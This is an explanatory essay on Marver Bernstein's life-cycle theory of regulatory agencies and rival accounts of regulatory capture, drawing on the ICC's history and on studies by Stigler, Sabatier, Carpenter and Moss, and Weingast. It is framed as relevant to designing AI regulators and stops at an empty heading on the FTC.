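# Marver Bernstein's life-cycle theory of regulatory agencies and the design of AI regulators

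## Bernstein's theory: the four stages of a regulatory commission

According to the life-cycle theory of regulatory agencies, government commissions that regulate business tend to age somewhat as people do. They start out energetic and on the public's side, lose their outside supporters over the years, and end up serving the industry that Congress told them to control. Marver Bernstein, a political scientist at Princeton, gave the classic statement of the theory in *Regulating Business by Independent Commission* (1955), a critical study of US federal regulation. Writers on regulation usually call the end state capture, meaning that the regulated firms have, through their own efforts, turned the regulator away from the public interest and toward their own. If Bernstein was right, a strong start does not protect a regulator from capture, so the theory bears on the AI regulators that legislators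 and researchers proposed in 2025 and 2026.

### Taking regulation out of politics

An independent commission is a US regulatory body led by several members with fixed terms, which Congress has placed outside the president's direct control. It typically writes rules, investigates firms and decides individual cases, so it does some of the work of all three branches of government. The form began in the states, where legislatures first tried to regulate through clauses in statutes and franchises, found this clumsy, and turned to commissions in the nineteenth century to deal with the railroads, according to the encyclopedia article *Regulation of Industry*. Congress created the first federal commission, the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC), in 1887. Many more followed in the Progressive Era of the early twentieth century, and a history in American Heritage suggests that their sponsors expected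 too much of them.

Part of the motive was that state and local governments could not control firms that operated across the continent, as Trimm (1967) points out in *A Socio-Structural Analysis of Selected Federal Regulatory Agencies Affecting Business Management*. The public also did not trust the market to discipline these firms. Congress could have given the job to an ordinary department, but reformers preferred commissions because they thought regulation needed experts, continuity from one administration to the next, and fairness between the parties to a case. They expected party politics to spoil all three. A federal board still held this belief in 1944. Bernstein, in a later essay, *The Regulatory Process* (1961), quoted its warning that handing railroad rates to an executive officer would be a move "toward politics rather than away".

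Presidents did not always respect the arrangement. *Appointments of Commissioners* recounts that Calvin Coolidge asked a member of the Tariff Commission for an undated letter of resignation as the condition of reappointment, and that Franklin Roosevelt tried to remove William Humphrey from the Federal Trade Commission. The Supreme Court ruled against Roosevelt in 1935, and that ruling protected the commissions that Bernstein studied.

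### Gestation and youth

Bernstein divided a commission's life into gestation, youth, maturity and old age. He gave the periods no fixed lengths and allowed that some commissions skip one, so he was describing a rough pattern. The ICC is the natural test case because it is the oldest commission. Much of the evidence comes from Samuel Huntington's article *The Marasmus of the ICC* (1952), published three years before Bernstein's book. (Marasmus is a slow wasting of the body.) Huntington saw two periods in the ICC's history, so dividing it into Bernstein's four stages is somewhat forced.

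Gestation is the period before the agency exists. Some group suffers from a business practice for years, often twenty or more by Bernstein's estimate, and organizes to get a law, which the industry resists. Congress finally passes a compromise that addresses the abuses of the previous decade and is vague on the points where the two sides could not agree. The campaigners tend to mistake the statute for victory, and many of them stop campaigning.

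In the railroads' case, farmers paid exorbitant and discriminatory rates, and commercial shippers had similar complaints. They first won state laws regulating the railroads. After the Supreme Court struck down state regulation of interstate traffic in 1886, they turned to Congress, which created the ICC within a year. President Cleveland backed the bill and appointed a respected judge, Thomas Cooley, to the first commission.

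In Bernstein's account, a young commission begins in a crusading mood. Its members read their powers broadly. Its staff are keen but know the industry less well than the companies do, and the companies have better lawyers. Because the statute is vague, the companies contest it in court, and years can pass before the commissioners learn what they are allowed to do. Meanwhile, the president and the legislators who passed the act turn to other problems. The commission is left with few allies against a well-organized opponent, and this pushes it into the next stage more than any change of heart among its members.

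The ICC fits Bernstein's account of the courts very well but his account of early vigor rather badly. Railroads and judges kept it weak for two decades, and in 1897 the Supreme Court denied that it had any power to set future rates. Its best years came after the Hepburn Act of 1906, when Congress, at Theodore Roosevelt's urging, enlarged the commission and gave it power to prescribe maximum rates. In 1911 the commissioners refused the railroads' first general request for higher rates, and they refused or reduced most later requests until March 1918. Huntington called the decade after the Hepburn Act the peak of the commission's power and prestige. The ICC was therefore most energetic between the ages of nineteen and about thirty, because outside support had revived. This is hard to reconcile with any theory in which an agency is most vigorous in its early years and then declines.

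### Maturity and old age

Bernstein calls maturity "the process of devitalization". By this stage, regulation is no longer controversial. The courts have mostly settled what the commission may do, and its staff have become professionals with careers to protect who rely on precedent and routine. A backlog of cases leaves no time for planning. The commissioners come to see themselves more as managers responsible for the industry's general health than as police. Congress shows little interest unless a constituent complains. Bernstein thought that by the end of this stage the commission has surrendered to the firms it regulates.

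*A Representative Legislature and Regulatory Agency Capture* (Weingast, 1978) restated the mechanism in terms of politicians' incentives. While a mass movement for regulation lasts, a legislator can win votes by supporting strict regulation. Once it fades, only the industry still rewards politicians for what they do on the issue, so they respond to the industry. On this reading, much of the decline happens because other groups lose interest, and the firms only have to stay involved.

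Huntington's account of the ICC after the First World War is close to this. The commission had already ended the worst discrimination, so the shippers lost interest. Cities grew and the farm lobby weakened. Harding and Coolidge did not favor restrictive regulation. The railroads had decided to accept the commission, as the railroad lawyer Richard Olney had advised in the 1890s. He had predicted that it would become "a sort of barrier between the railroad corporations and the people". The commissioners needed political backing, and they turned to the railroads for it.

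To show what the railroads got in return, Huntington compared an index of freight rates with one of wholesale prices, both set to 100 in 1913. The two moved roughly together until 1915. From 1924 through 1929 the commission held rates at about 165, while prices had fallen back to about 140. Prices dropped by more than 30 percent between 1929 and 1932, while freight rates rose slightly. In 1945 rates stood at 173.8 and prices at 151.6. Huntington called this gap the price of railroad support. Postwar inflation had closed it by 1950, despite several general rate increases.

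The trucking episode is perhaps more telling. In its 1932 annual report, the commission admitted that almost nobody wanted truck rates regulated to protect shippers. The demand came chiefly from the railroads, which wanted minimum rates to stop truckers from undercutting them. The commission still endorsed regulation. Congress gave it authority over trucks in 1935 and over inland barges in 1940, both times despite opposition from the main farm organizations.

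In old age, which Bernstein's heading calls "debility and decline", the commission comes mainly to protect the industry's existing position and its own. Procedures become rigid, and able people avoid working there. Congress and the budget office see little reason to spend more on an agency that does so little, and the economy changes around it. Bernstein expected this to continue until a scandal or an emergency exposed the failure and forced politicians to reconsider what the regulation was for. Weingast reads the theory more strictly, as allowing no recovery.

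By 1952 the ICC showed most of the signs of decline that Huntington could measure. The Supreme Court had upheld it in about 93 percent of cases from 1936 through 1940, but in 74 percent from 1946 through 1950. Its staff was shrinking. Barge operators who had complained in the mid-1930s about the relation between rail and barge rates waited until July 1948 for a decision. Farm groups and most shippers had turned against the commission, other federal agencies fought it in court, and a new transportation office in the Department of Commerce was taking over the lead on policy. Its only steady supporter was the railroad industry, which was losing business to trucks and aircraft.

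Huntington, unlike Bernstein, thought an agency's health depends on changing supporters as the balance of political forces shifts, not on its age. By that measure, the ICC adapted successfully when it turned to the railroads around 1920, and its mistake was failing to adapt again when transport next changed. Posner (1974), in *Theories of Economic Regulation*, later objected that accounts of regulators falling to industry lacked a theoretical foundation. The economist George Stigler argued that industries obtain regulation for their own benefit from the start. If so, agencies don't go through the early public-spirited stage that Bernstein described.

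### Had the ICC really changed sides?

Charles Morgan, the ICC's chief carrier research analyst, disagreed with Huntington in *The ICC Re-Examined* (1953), an exchange in the *Yale Law Journal*. Morgan argued that a rate increase does not favor the railroads if they need the money to provide the service that shippers want. He thought rates should be compared with railroad costs, not wholesale prices. He also listed decisions that went against the railroads: a 10 percent rate cut in 1922, the refusal of an increase in the western district in 1926, and a 1931 ruling that granted only a small part of what they had requested. Finally, he considered the freight index faulty because it moved whenever the mix of goods on the trains changed.

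Huntington accepted the criticism of the index as "quite valid" but kept using the index as the best available for those years. He replied to the other criticisms that he had only described whom the commission's decisions helped and had not said whether the decisions were wise.

That reply preserves the description but somewhat weakens the explanation. Congress had ordered the commission, in the Transportation Act of 1920, to set rates at which the railroads as a whole would earn a fair return. A commission that raised rates after 1920 may have been drifting toward the industry or obeying a new law, and we cannot tell which from the gap between two indexes. The commission's treatment of the barge lines is harder to excuse as obedience to the law, because in 1940 Congress had declared a policy of fair and impartial regulation of every form of transport.

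### Independence as a source of weakness

Bernstein argued that independence, which most reformers of the time considered a commission's chief protection, was one of the causes of its decline. Regulation moves money between groups, so it is political whatever its form, and somebody with political influence has to defend it. A department has a cabinet secretary and a president who will share the blame if things go badly, but a commission has neither. A president who cannot direct a commission gets little credit for its successes and has little reason to spend effort on it. The commission faces the congressional committees alone, and on the subject it regulates, those committees hear from the industry more than from anyone else. It therefore ends up relying on the firms it regulates, because only they follow its work every day.

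Presidents did neglect the commissions. Bernstein reported in 1961 that they had given commission appointments a low priority, and he cited James Landis, a former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), who said the White House had shown little concern for a decade about finding good people. Bernstein noted that if commissioners were weaker than other agency heads, this was the opposite of what advocates of independent commissions had promised.

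The railroads' behavior supports the same conclusion. They fought a 1937 plan to place the ICC inside an executive department. In 1950 President Truman proposed to strengthen the chairmen of several commissions and have the president appoint them. Railroad witnesses and their allies dominated the Senate hearings. The Senate rejected the plan for the ICC by 66 votes to 13, but five days later it let nearly identical plans for the trade and power commissions stand. Huntington credited the railroads with the ICC plan's defeat, though he noted in a footnote that the Senate rejected the communications commission's plan on the same day, by a much narrower margin.

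Huntington proposed abolishing the ICC as an independent agency and putting separate rail, road and water commissions inside the Department of Commerce. The secretary would issue general policy directives but could not dismiss commissioners or dictate the result of a case. In the 1953 exchange, Huntington argued that independence reduced the president's control over an agency without increasing Congress's, so the agency was under less control overall.

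C. Dickerman Williams, who had been the Commerce Department's general counsel, answered him there. Williams said that whoever writes the directives decides the cases, and that policy at Commerce changed abruptly with each new secretary. He also cited a *Washington Post* report from that spring that the secretary of commerce favored a bill to speed up the railroads' general rate increases and that the ICC opposed it. Moving a regulator closer to the president changes which pressures reach it, and the new pressures may not serve the public any better. Huntington granted that independence had some benefit, since the ICC's handling of individual cases had never produced anything like a scandal, even though its general policy favored one industry.

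### Bernstein's doubts in 1961

Six years after the book, Bernstein was much less sure of what anyone knew. He wrote that the claim that regulated interests capture their regulators had gained credence "partly by repetition" and partly from the general literature on American politics, while in-depth studies had rarely appeared. He did not name his own book, but it was part of that literature. Statistical tests of the claim came later.

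With three assistants, Bernstein had begun to compare seven federal programs, including truck regulation at the ICC, the registration of new securities at the SEC, vaccine licensing at the National Institutes of Health and reactor licensing at the Atomic Energy Commission. His first working hypothesis was that the regulatory work of commissions is analogous to that of ordinary departments and can usefully be compared with it. In support, he wrote that the differences among commissions in policy and political setting probably matter more than their similar structure. The SEC's program looked more like vaccine licensing, which ordinary civil servants ran inside a department, than like the work of the ICC. If that is right, it is hard to see why all commissions should share one life cycle, or why independence should be the cause of their problems. He now proposed that regulation works best when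 several conditions are met together, including that political leaders actively support it, the industry keeps some competition, and a license is not worth so much that firms will do anything to get one.

Bernstein thought safety regulation was an exception. No firm wants to build an unsafe reactor or sell an unsafe vaccine, so regulator and firm can largely agree on what the public interest is. Vaccine licensing relied on discussion and negotiation with a small number of manufacturers and led to little or no litigation. Bernstein took this closeness as a sign that the program was working, although he had treated closeness as the main sign that regulation had gone wrong at the ICC. An outsider cannot tell whether a program is working just from seeing that regulators and company scientists are on easy terms. And even if both want to prevent accidents, the firm and the public may well disagree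 about how much the firm should spend to prevent them.

Nuclear power raised a further difficulty. Reactor technology was changing fast and nobody was certain what safety required, so the licensing staff had to consult the reactor companies constantly. The staff also had to consider the companies' finances until reactors could be run at a profit. Bernstein concluded that regulating the industry and promoting it would be hard to keep apart for several years. Private reactor licensing dated only from 1954, yet its regulators were already close to the industry, for reasons unrelated to age or a fading reform movement. Congress separated the two jobs in 1974, when it broke up the Atomic Energy Commission and gave licensing to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

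## Later explanations of why regulators come to serve industry

Richard Posner, a federal judge who also wrote on the economics of law, thought that Bernstein's comparison with human aging hid the real cause of decline. In *The Concept of Regulatory Capture*, Posner (2014) wrote that a life cycle "misleadingly suggests an internal process". People grow old and die without being attacked, but the commissions in Bernstein's book decline because the regulated firms defeat them. Posner compared this to a war that the firms win, making the agency their vassal.

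On this definition, capture requires a conflict. If a legislature passes a law to shelter an industry, for instance by keeping out new competitors, the agency that enforces it is doing its job and has not been captured. Paul Sabatier (1977), in *Regulatory Policy-Making*, noted that several scholars believed Congress had always meant some of the older commissions to let their industries largely regulate themselves. Their examples included the ICC and the Civil Aeronautics Board (CAB), which regulated airlines. If those scholars are right, these agencies did not decay, because they were doing what Congress intended from the start.

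Posner's comparison with war also leaves out damage that occurs without an attack. In Bernstein's account, much of the damage comes when an agency's supporters drift away and its staff settle into routine. Sabatier, a political scientist, described how most organizations settle into routine. Superiors and outsiders add rules to prevent misconduct, the more inventive people leave, and those who stay prefer safe decisions. This internal process explains why an old agency might be timid, but it doesn't fully explain why the agency would favor the industry, and later writers disagree about the reason.

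### Industries that seek regulation

Stigler wrote in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and that officials run it mainly for the industry's benefit. Political scientists call this view "cartel by design".

Stigler started from the premise that governments can compel people, and that this power is worth a lot to firms. An industry can use it to get cash subsidies, keep out new competitors, hold back substitute products, or fix prices. Stigler expected any industry with enough political power to try to control entry, because a cash subsidy attracts new firms that take a share of it. His example was the quota on oil imports, which cost Americans about $5 billion a year in higher prices. The industry would have been equally happy with $2.5 billion in cash, but the existing refiners would have had to share the cash with every newcomer.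 He also noted that the Civil Aeronautics Board had not let in a single new major airline since its creation in 1938.

His second premise is that voters have little reason to find out about a favor to one industry, let alone campaign against it, because it costs each of them very little. The industry gains a great deal and will give votes and campaign money in return. A legislator who refuses such favors to ten large industries makes determined enemies of all ten, and cannot win an election on the votes of people who mildly dislike the favors.

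If Stigler is right, lecturing commissioners about the public interest is useless. He said that criticizing the Interstate Commerce Commission for favoring railroads made as much sense as criticizing a grocery chain for selling groceries. He thought an agency's behavior could change, but not from within. The only way to get a different commission, in his view, was to change its political support and stop rewarding commissioners for their services to the carriers.

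Stigler's own evidence was thin. For eleven licensed occupations, from barbers to veterinarians, he tested whether states introduced licensing earlier where the occupation was larger or more concentrated in big cities, since both should give it more political weight. All nine statistically significant results matched his prediction, but more than half of the results were not significant, and he called the findings "not robust". He also studied state limits on truck weights, and critics have disputed what those limits show about the railroads' influence.

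Later events also fit Stigler's theory poorly. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, point out that within about a decade Congress and the agencies had deregulated airlines, trucking and natural gas, removing the barriers that, according to his theory, these industries had secured for themselves. Over roughly the same period, the government imposed environmental and consumer rules that industry opposed. Stigler had allowed for burdensome regulation but considered it exceptional. In 1976 his colleague Sam Peltzman proposed a milder version of the theory, in which officials balance consumers against producers to get the most political support. This version fits the record better, but it gives up the claim that the industry usually wins outright.

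The weakest point of Stigler's theory is how he decided what a regulation was for. He wrote in 1975 that "the truly intended effects should be deduced from the actual effects". The economist Roger Noll, quoted by Daniel Carpenter and David Moss (2014) in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, saw that this was close to circular. Every regulation moves money from some people to others, so anyone who looks for a winner will find one. If the winner's existence counts as proof that the winner arranged the regulation, it is hard to see what evidence could contradict the theory.

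### Agencies without an organized public

Stigler assumed that people with small stakes rarely organize. Sabatier (1975), in *Social movements and regulatory agencies*, studied what happens when they do. Bernstein had suggested that an agency's decay begins when the groups that wanted regulation fade away. Sabatier examined when an agency will try to build up such a group, and when the group can keep the agency regulating firmly after the public has lost interest.

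His premise is that regulators respond to whoever can help or hurt them. An organized group can complain to Congress, sue the agency or supply technical information it lacks. Officials can also point to the group's demands when they bargain with firms. Usually only the industry is organized well enough to do any of this for long. A vague statute makes the industry's pressure more effective, because the legislature has left the hard choices to the agency. Weingast's political cycles model, in which an agency follows whichever groups are active on its issue, rests on a similar premise.

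Sabatier's main addition was that an agency can organize its own allies. Between 1969 and 1972 the National Air Pollution Control Administration, a federal agency, organized citizens' groups around the country. In Chicago, a local air pollution group used its formal standing before the city's environmental appeals board to block settlements between the city's pollution department and local companies, which then had to negotiate stricter controls. The group also helped the department find low-sulfur coal.

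He thought such a group needed full-time staff, experts in most of the relevant fields, and a membership of about 0.1 percent of the area's voters. It could then keep an agency from letting the industry regulate itself for more than about two years at a time, but only while unemployment stayed under 8 percent, the country avoided a major war or depression, and the issue remained among the ten that people most often named as the country's most important.

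The last of these conditions considerably weakens the argument. The problem Bernstein described was that the public stops caring, and Sabatier's remedy seems to work only while a fair number of people still care. His cases also covered only a few years of young programs, so they cannot show that a citizens' group would keep an agency vigorous for thirty years. Sabatier thought that over five to ten years the balance of organized groups, and ultimately economic and technological change, would decide the outcome. He called these conclusions extremely tentative.

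The effect of supporters is also difficult to separate from the effect of the law. Under Illinois's 1963 air pollution act, officials had to weigh clean air against maximum employment and full industrial development. A new act in 1970 put the environment first, and policy became much more aggressive. The state's long-serving pollution administrator resisted the change for six months before his superiors asked him to retire. A cautious program had recovered, which the strict reading of Bernstein does not allow, but the new statute and new leadership contributed at least as much to the recovery as any citizens' group.

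### Deals between regulators and firms

In *The Life Cycle of Regulatory Agencies* (1999), the economist David Martimort built a mathematical model in which capture grows out of repeated dealings between an agency and an interest group. No court will enforce a promise to go easy on a firm in return for a favor, so each side keeps its promise only if it expects to gain more from future dealings than from cheating now. According to *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture* (De Chiara and Schwarz, 2021), Martimort wanted to explain why regulation becomes less efficient over time. He assumed that the politicians, the regulator and the firm stay around for a long time, and that the politicians cannot commit to what they will pay the regulator later. He worked out the rules that politicians would write to prevent a deal between the regulator and the firm.

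A small example, which is an illustration and not Martimort's model, shows when such a deal holds. Suppose that keeping the deal is worth 1 to each side in every period from the next one on, and that breaking it brings a gain of 4 now and ends the arrangement. Let d, the discount factor, be the value today of receiving 1 next period. Keeping the deal is then worth

d + d² + d³ + … = d/(1 − d).

The deal holds if d/(1 − d) is at least 4, where d is the discount factor, so d must be at least 0.8. At 0.9 the future is worth 9 and both sides keep their word, but at 0.7 it is worth about 2.3 and both would rather cheat. The discount factor also falls if the two may not meet again. An official who values next year at 0.95 of this year, but has only an 80 percent chance of still being in the job, has an effective d of 0.76, which is too low for the deal to hold.

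Repeated dealing between a firm and its regulator can explain by itself why capture lasts, but not why it grows, because a deal that holds in year thirty would also have held in year one. To explain an agency's decline, a model needs something that changes over time. In Martimort's model, the long-run outcome depends on how patient the players are and what they know, and it is plausible that a firm and a regulator need time to learn whether they can trust each other. But outsiders can rarely observe patience or private information, so the explanation is hard to test on a real agency.

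De Chiara and Schwarz changed one assumption and found that staff turnover may not stop a firm from influencing its regulators. In their model, the firm lasts indefinitely, but each regulator serves only once. The firm rewards lenient regulators with jobs, a practice known as the revolving door. It cannot put the offer in a contract, but hiring is public, so each new regulator can see how the firm treated earlier ones. A bribe has to stay secret, so it cannot build the firm's reputation for rewarding leniency. If the firm is patient enough, regulators believe the implied promise, even though none stays long enough to build a relationship with it.

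De Chiara and Schwarz cite mixed evidence on regulators' actual careers. Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018) found that US patent examiners granted more patents to the law firms that later employed them. The difference shrank when outside conditions such as a recession made hiring less likely, as one would expect if examiners were seeking jobs there. But DeHaan and colleagues (2015) found that SEC lawyers who later joined law firms had, if anything, enforced the law a little more aggressively, perhaps because a tough record shows skill. Those who joined firms in Washington tended to be more lenient.

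### How much capture, and how to prove it

Carpenter and Moss were concerned more with how readily people diagnose capture than with finding a new cause. They count a shift toward the industry as capture only if it is consistent or repeated and happens "by the intent and action of the industry itself". Unlike Posner's definition, theirs covers laws that an industry obtained for itself as well as agencies that it overcame.

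Carpenter and Moss also describe corrosive capture, in which firms get regulators to weaken rules or stop enforcing them. Bernstein and Stigler worried mainly about regulation that protects firms from competition. Carpenter and Moss think corrosive capture has since become more common. Posner agreed that firms now mostly try to weaken regulation, but concluded that the term "capture" was therefore no longer useful.

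They then distinguish strong from weak capture by the degree of harm. Under strong capture, the public would be better off with no regulation, or with a completely new policy and agency. Under weak capture, the industry's influence reduces the benefit of regulation but does not eliminate it. Suppose, for illustration, that a regulation brings benefits of 100 at a cost of 60, a net gain of 40. If the industry's influence reduces the benefits by 15, the public still gains 25 and capture is weak. If it reduces them by 50, the public loses 10 and capture is strong. Because the test is whether the public still comes out ahead, an agency that considers only its industry's interests could in principle be weakly captured.

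The harm that capture does probably depends on the type of agency. Sabatier repeats an argument by Lazarus (1973) that an agency which merely polices an industry can, if captured, do little more harm than having no agency. An agency that controls prices and entry can give firms power they never had before, so strong capture of the kind Stigler described is a greater danger there.

Carpenter and Moss ask anyone who alleges capture to do three things:

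- state what the public interest required, in a form that others could show to be wrong
- show that policy moved away from it and toward the industry
- show that the industry meant to bring this about, and did enough to have plausibly caused a good part of the shift

Many well-known claims fail this test. Scholars have often quoted Olney's 1892 letter about the ICC, in which he predicted that the commission would lean further toward the railroads' view as it got older. Carpenter and Moss observe that the letter shows only what one interested lawyer expected. Even for the CAB, which they consider the closest to a proven case, there is no firm proof that the airlines' own actions caused the policy.

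Claims that industry swayed a regulator don't always hold up against the historical record. In 1927 the Federal Radio Commission refused to widen the broadcast band, and later writers attributed the decision to the quiet influence of existing stations that wanted to keep out competitors. Moss and Carpenter report in the book's *Conclusion* that Moss and Jonathan Decker reviewed the record and found no sign of improper pressure. Every major group, including listeners and radio manufacturers, had supported the decision.

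Carpenter and Moss argue for preventing capture instead of abolishing captured agencies. Some agencies seem to resist industry better than others, so it should be possible to learn how they do it. Abolishing a weakly captured agency loses whatever good it still does, and if the firms wanted to escape regulation, abolition gives them what they wanted. In bad cases of corrosive capture, a government can replace the agency, as the Interior Department did with its offshore oil regulator after the Deepwater Horizon spill of 2010.

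The argument depends on their belief that strong capture is rare, but that belief is less well supported than it looks. They say that credible evidence of strong capture is hard to find, but few cases could meet their standard of proof, since firms seldom write down that they intend to harm the public. They accept that their standard may miss real cases and consider false accusations the more common error. That may well be true of newspaper columns and congressional speeches, but it does not show how many agencies are badly captured.

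### Protection without capture

One reason for the strict standard comes from Carpenter's earlier work on drug approval. *Protection without Capture* (Carpenter 2004) presents a model in which large, established firms do better with the regulator even when all firms have the same political influence.

The regulator has to decide when to stop studying a new product and approve it. Approval is hard to undo, and a dangerous product would ruin the agency's reputation, but patients press for quick decisions. The harm seen in trials up to time t is

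X(t) = μt + σz(t),

where μ is the product's true danger, σ measures how noisy the trials are, and z(t) is a random term with mean zero and variance t. The average harm per unit of time, X(t)/t, therefore has variance σ²/t. Waiting makes the estimate of danger better, but by less and less as time passes.

A regulator already knows a firm that has submitted many products, so it starts with less uncertainty about the firm's next one and has less to learn by waiting. Such a firm can expect a faster and more likely approval, even if its safety reputation is somewhat below average. The first drug for a disease is also approved faster than later ones, even better ones, because it meets patients' most urgent demand. Larger firms tend to be first, and they can survive a delay that would cripple a start-up.

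A pattern that Stigler would have read as proof of capture can thus arise even when no firm has used political influence. Carpenter did not show that this happens at any particular agency, and he noted that real political influence could add to established firms' advantages. His result may complicate the life-cycle theory, because an agency presumably gets to know its regular firms better over time. Established firms could therefore do increasingly well under an aging regulator that had stayed honest.

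### What each explanation predicts

Stigler and Bernstein disagree most sharply about an agency's first years. If Stigler is right, records from those years should usually show the industry asking for the law and profiting from it, whereas Bernstein would expect the industry to fight it. Thirty years later, an agency that favors its industry looks much the same under either theory, so a study of only old agencies cannot distinguish between the two theories.

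| Explanation | At the agency's birth | Decades later | Is decline reversible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bernstein: life-cycle theory | Energetic and on the public's side, but inexperienced and short of allies | Protects the industry's position and its own | Perhaps, if a scandal or emergency forces politicians to act |
| Stigler: cartel by design | Already serves the industry that sought it | Still serves the industry, so there has been no decline | The agency changes only if its political support changes |
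| Sabatier: organized constituency | Can be aggressive if it has strong legal powers and organized supporters | Favors the industry unless an organized public group keeps watch | Yes, and the agency can help to build the group |
| Martimort: repeated dealing | Regulation is at its most efficient | Less efficient, depending on the players' patience and information | Possibly, if new rules make deals harder to sustain |
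| Carpenter and Moss: degrees of capture | No fixed prediction, since agencies differ | Some weak capture in most agencies, strong capture in few | Yes, usually without abolishing the agency |

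## Do regulators decline with age? What the studies found

Bernstein admitted in 1961 that hardly anyone had studied capture in depth. Researchers who later followed agencies over time mostly found no regular decline with age. But there are few such studies, and they measured things like budgets and political support, because it is much harder to measure whose interests an agency serves.

### Evidence from an agency's early years

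Only an agency's early years can show whether Bernstein or Stigler is right about that agency, and Weingast complained that Stigler had not looked at those years. Stigler's evidence on the ICC came from the 1920s and 1930s, when the commission protected the railroads from trucks. The commission was more than thirty years old by then, so Bernstein would also have expected it to protect the railroads.

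Two economists, Spann and Erickson, examined the ICC's first years, from 1887 to 1893. Before regulation, railroads often charged more for a short trip on a line with no competition than for a longer trip on a route served by several railroads. When these differences ended, short-haul rates fell but long-haul rates rose, and Spann and Erickson calculated that the losses from the higher rates exceeded the gains from the lower ones. They inferred that support from the general public could not explain the law and that the law had created a cartel.

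Weingast replied that nobody had claimed the whole public wanted the law. Farmers and merchants had campaigned for it, and they gained from cheaper short hauls. The higher long-haul rates still look like a reward for the railroads. To answer this, Weingast relied on a 1977 dissertation by Thomas Ulen, which argued that the railroads' price-fixing agreements rose and fell with the business cycle. On this account, business was improving, so the agreements would have recovered without a commission, and the ICC added only the benefit to farmers and other short-haul shippers. This argument depends heavily on one model of what would have happened without the ICC. It also shows only that the law helped farmers, which doesn't establish that the young commission was vigorous.

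William Jordan found that airline fares were higher on regulated routes than on comparable unregulated ones, and concluded that the Civil Aeronautics Board existed to protect producers. Weingast noticed that in Jordan's data the gap was negligible in the late 1940s and appeared only about a decade later. This timing fits Bernstein's theory of gradual decline better than the view that the Board was designed to run a cartel.

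### Eight agencies over their whole lives

The most direct test of Bernstein's theory is Meier and Plumlee's *Regulatory Administration and Organizational Rigidity* (1978). They took the theory to mean that as an agency ages, it loses political support, falls under the control of the regulated industry, and becomes rigid. They looked for these changes over the entire lifetimes of eight regulatory agencies. None of the three consistently came with age. Meier and Plumlee concluded that policymakers should reconsider the reasons they usually accept for regulatory failure.

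The study covered agencies' whole lifetimes, so it avoided Stigler's mistake of looking only at old ones. Its eight cases are enough to refute the claim that every agency declines, but too few to show how often agencies decline. Bernstein described a rough pattern with exceptions, so he could have accepted a few healthy old agencies. The study also does not test for capture under Carpenter and Moss's standard, which requires proof that the firms' own actions changed the policy.

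Withane (1988), in *A Cycle of Organizational Strategy*, also followed eight US regulatory agencies over time and found that they moved from defensive strategies to analytical ones and then to growth strategies, roughly the reverse of Bernstein's sequence. But an agency can grow while serving its industry, as the ICC did when it took over truck regulation.

### Weingast's budget test

In Weingast's political cycles model, Congress controls an agency through the committee that oversees it. Creating the agency takes a majority of the whole legislature, but afterward the committee can steer it alone. Once voters lose interest in the issue, the members with the most reason to join the committee are those with regulated firms in their districts. A member without such firms can also benefit, by getting the agency to go easy on firms in a colleague's district in return for a favor from that colleague's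 committee. Policy therefore shifts in the industry's favor. If voters start to care again, the same process works in reverse.

Weingast tested the model by looking at what Congress funded. Courts can overturn an agency's decision if it lacks substantial evidence. Firms supply evidence for their own side, but unorganized consumers do not, so an agency that wants to rule for consumers has to do the research itself. Weingast reasoned that Congress would fund this research if it wanted to help consumers, and underfund it if it wanted the agency to depend on organized groups. He studied five new or recently reformed programs, because Congress seldom changes the pattern of a budget much after setting it.

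| Program | Fiscal years | Average yearly growth in funds for analysis or similar work | Comparison | Which model fits, according to Weingast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer Product Safety Commission | 1974–76 | 1% | Whole budget: 10% | Political cycles |
| Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) | 1972–76 | 28% (standards) | Enforcement: 48% | Political cycles |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | 1972–76 | 27% (antitrust) | Antitrust in 1966–70: 2% | Political cycles |
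| Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | 1963–67 | 69% (drug evaluation) | Drug evaluation in 1958–62: 20% | None |
| Atomic Energy Commission and its successor | 1972–76 | 41% (standards) | Licensing: 45% | Political cycles |

The budget figures alone don't settle the matter. Congress let the Consumer Product Safety Commission's budget for analysis grow by only 1 percent when the commission had asked for 44 percent, which is what a believer in cartel by design would expect. Weingast answered that consumers were organized too, so a commission without its own analysts would have to depend on both industry and consumer groups. He pointed to the petitions outsiders could file. By July 1976 the commission had granted six of the twelve industry petitions it had ruled on, and three of the nine from consumer groups.

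But industry had an advantage in writing the standards. The law required the commission to invite outsiders to draft them, and the commission was unwilling to pay a consumer group's full costs. For swimming pool slides, the commissioners unanimously preferred a $166,450 proposal from a consumer league and a testing society. They would not pay the full amount, so the manufacturers' trade association wrote the standard with a contribution of $14,175. American bicycle makers hid among their proposed safety standards design rules meant to keep out foreign bicycles. Angry cyclists got the proposal sent back for further study.

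OSHA produced only four new safety standards in its first four years. Weingast saw this as a compromise between labor and business, so he counted it as evidence against the life-cycle theory, under which labor should have done well at the start. But Bernstein expected young agencies to be inexperienced and to have trouble getting much done, so OSHA's slow start contradicts Weingast's version of the theory more than Bernstein's.

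Nuclear power regulation did not begin with a reform movement that could later fade, because Congress had created the industry. Weingast asked whether Congress would rescue the industry once environmental groups opposed it. In 1971 a court ruled that every new plant needed an environmental impact statement. Congress could have exempted the plants, as it had exempted the railroads from antitrust law in 1948, but it let the ruling stand. Orders for new reactors fell from 36 in 1973 to one in 1976, largely because costs had risen. The budget still slightly favored the industry, because Congress gave the regulators more than they had requested for licensing and less for writing standards. Weingast lacked detailed budget figures for the 1960s, so he could not show that Congress had changed its behavior when environmentalists began opposing the industry.

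No model fitted the FDA. In 1962, after the drug thalidomide caused birth defects in Europe, Congress required companies to prove that new drugs were effective as well as safe. Money for evaluating drugs then grew, as the political cycles model predicts. But several economists found that fewer new drugs reached the market and concluded that consumers were worse off on balance, though some ignored the benefit of keeping unsafe drugs out. No one had shown that the drug companies gained, either. Weingast suggested that Congress might have misjudged what the law would do.

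That may well be right, but his method was inconsistent. He judged the FDA by what its rules did for the public, and the other agencies mostly by their budgets and activities. Some of them might have failed the test he applied to the FDA. Weingast called his conclusions tentative and said someone still needed to study the economic effects of each agency's decisions.

### The Federal Trade Commission's revival

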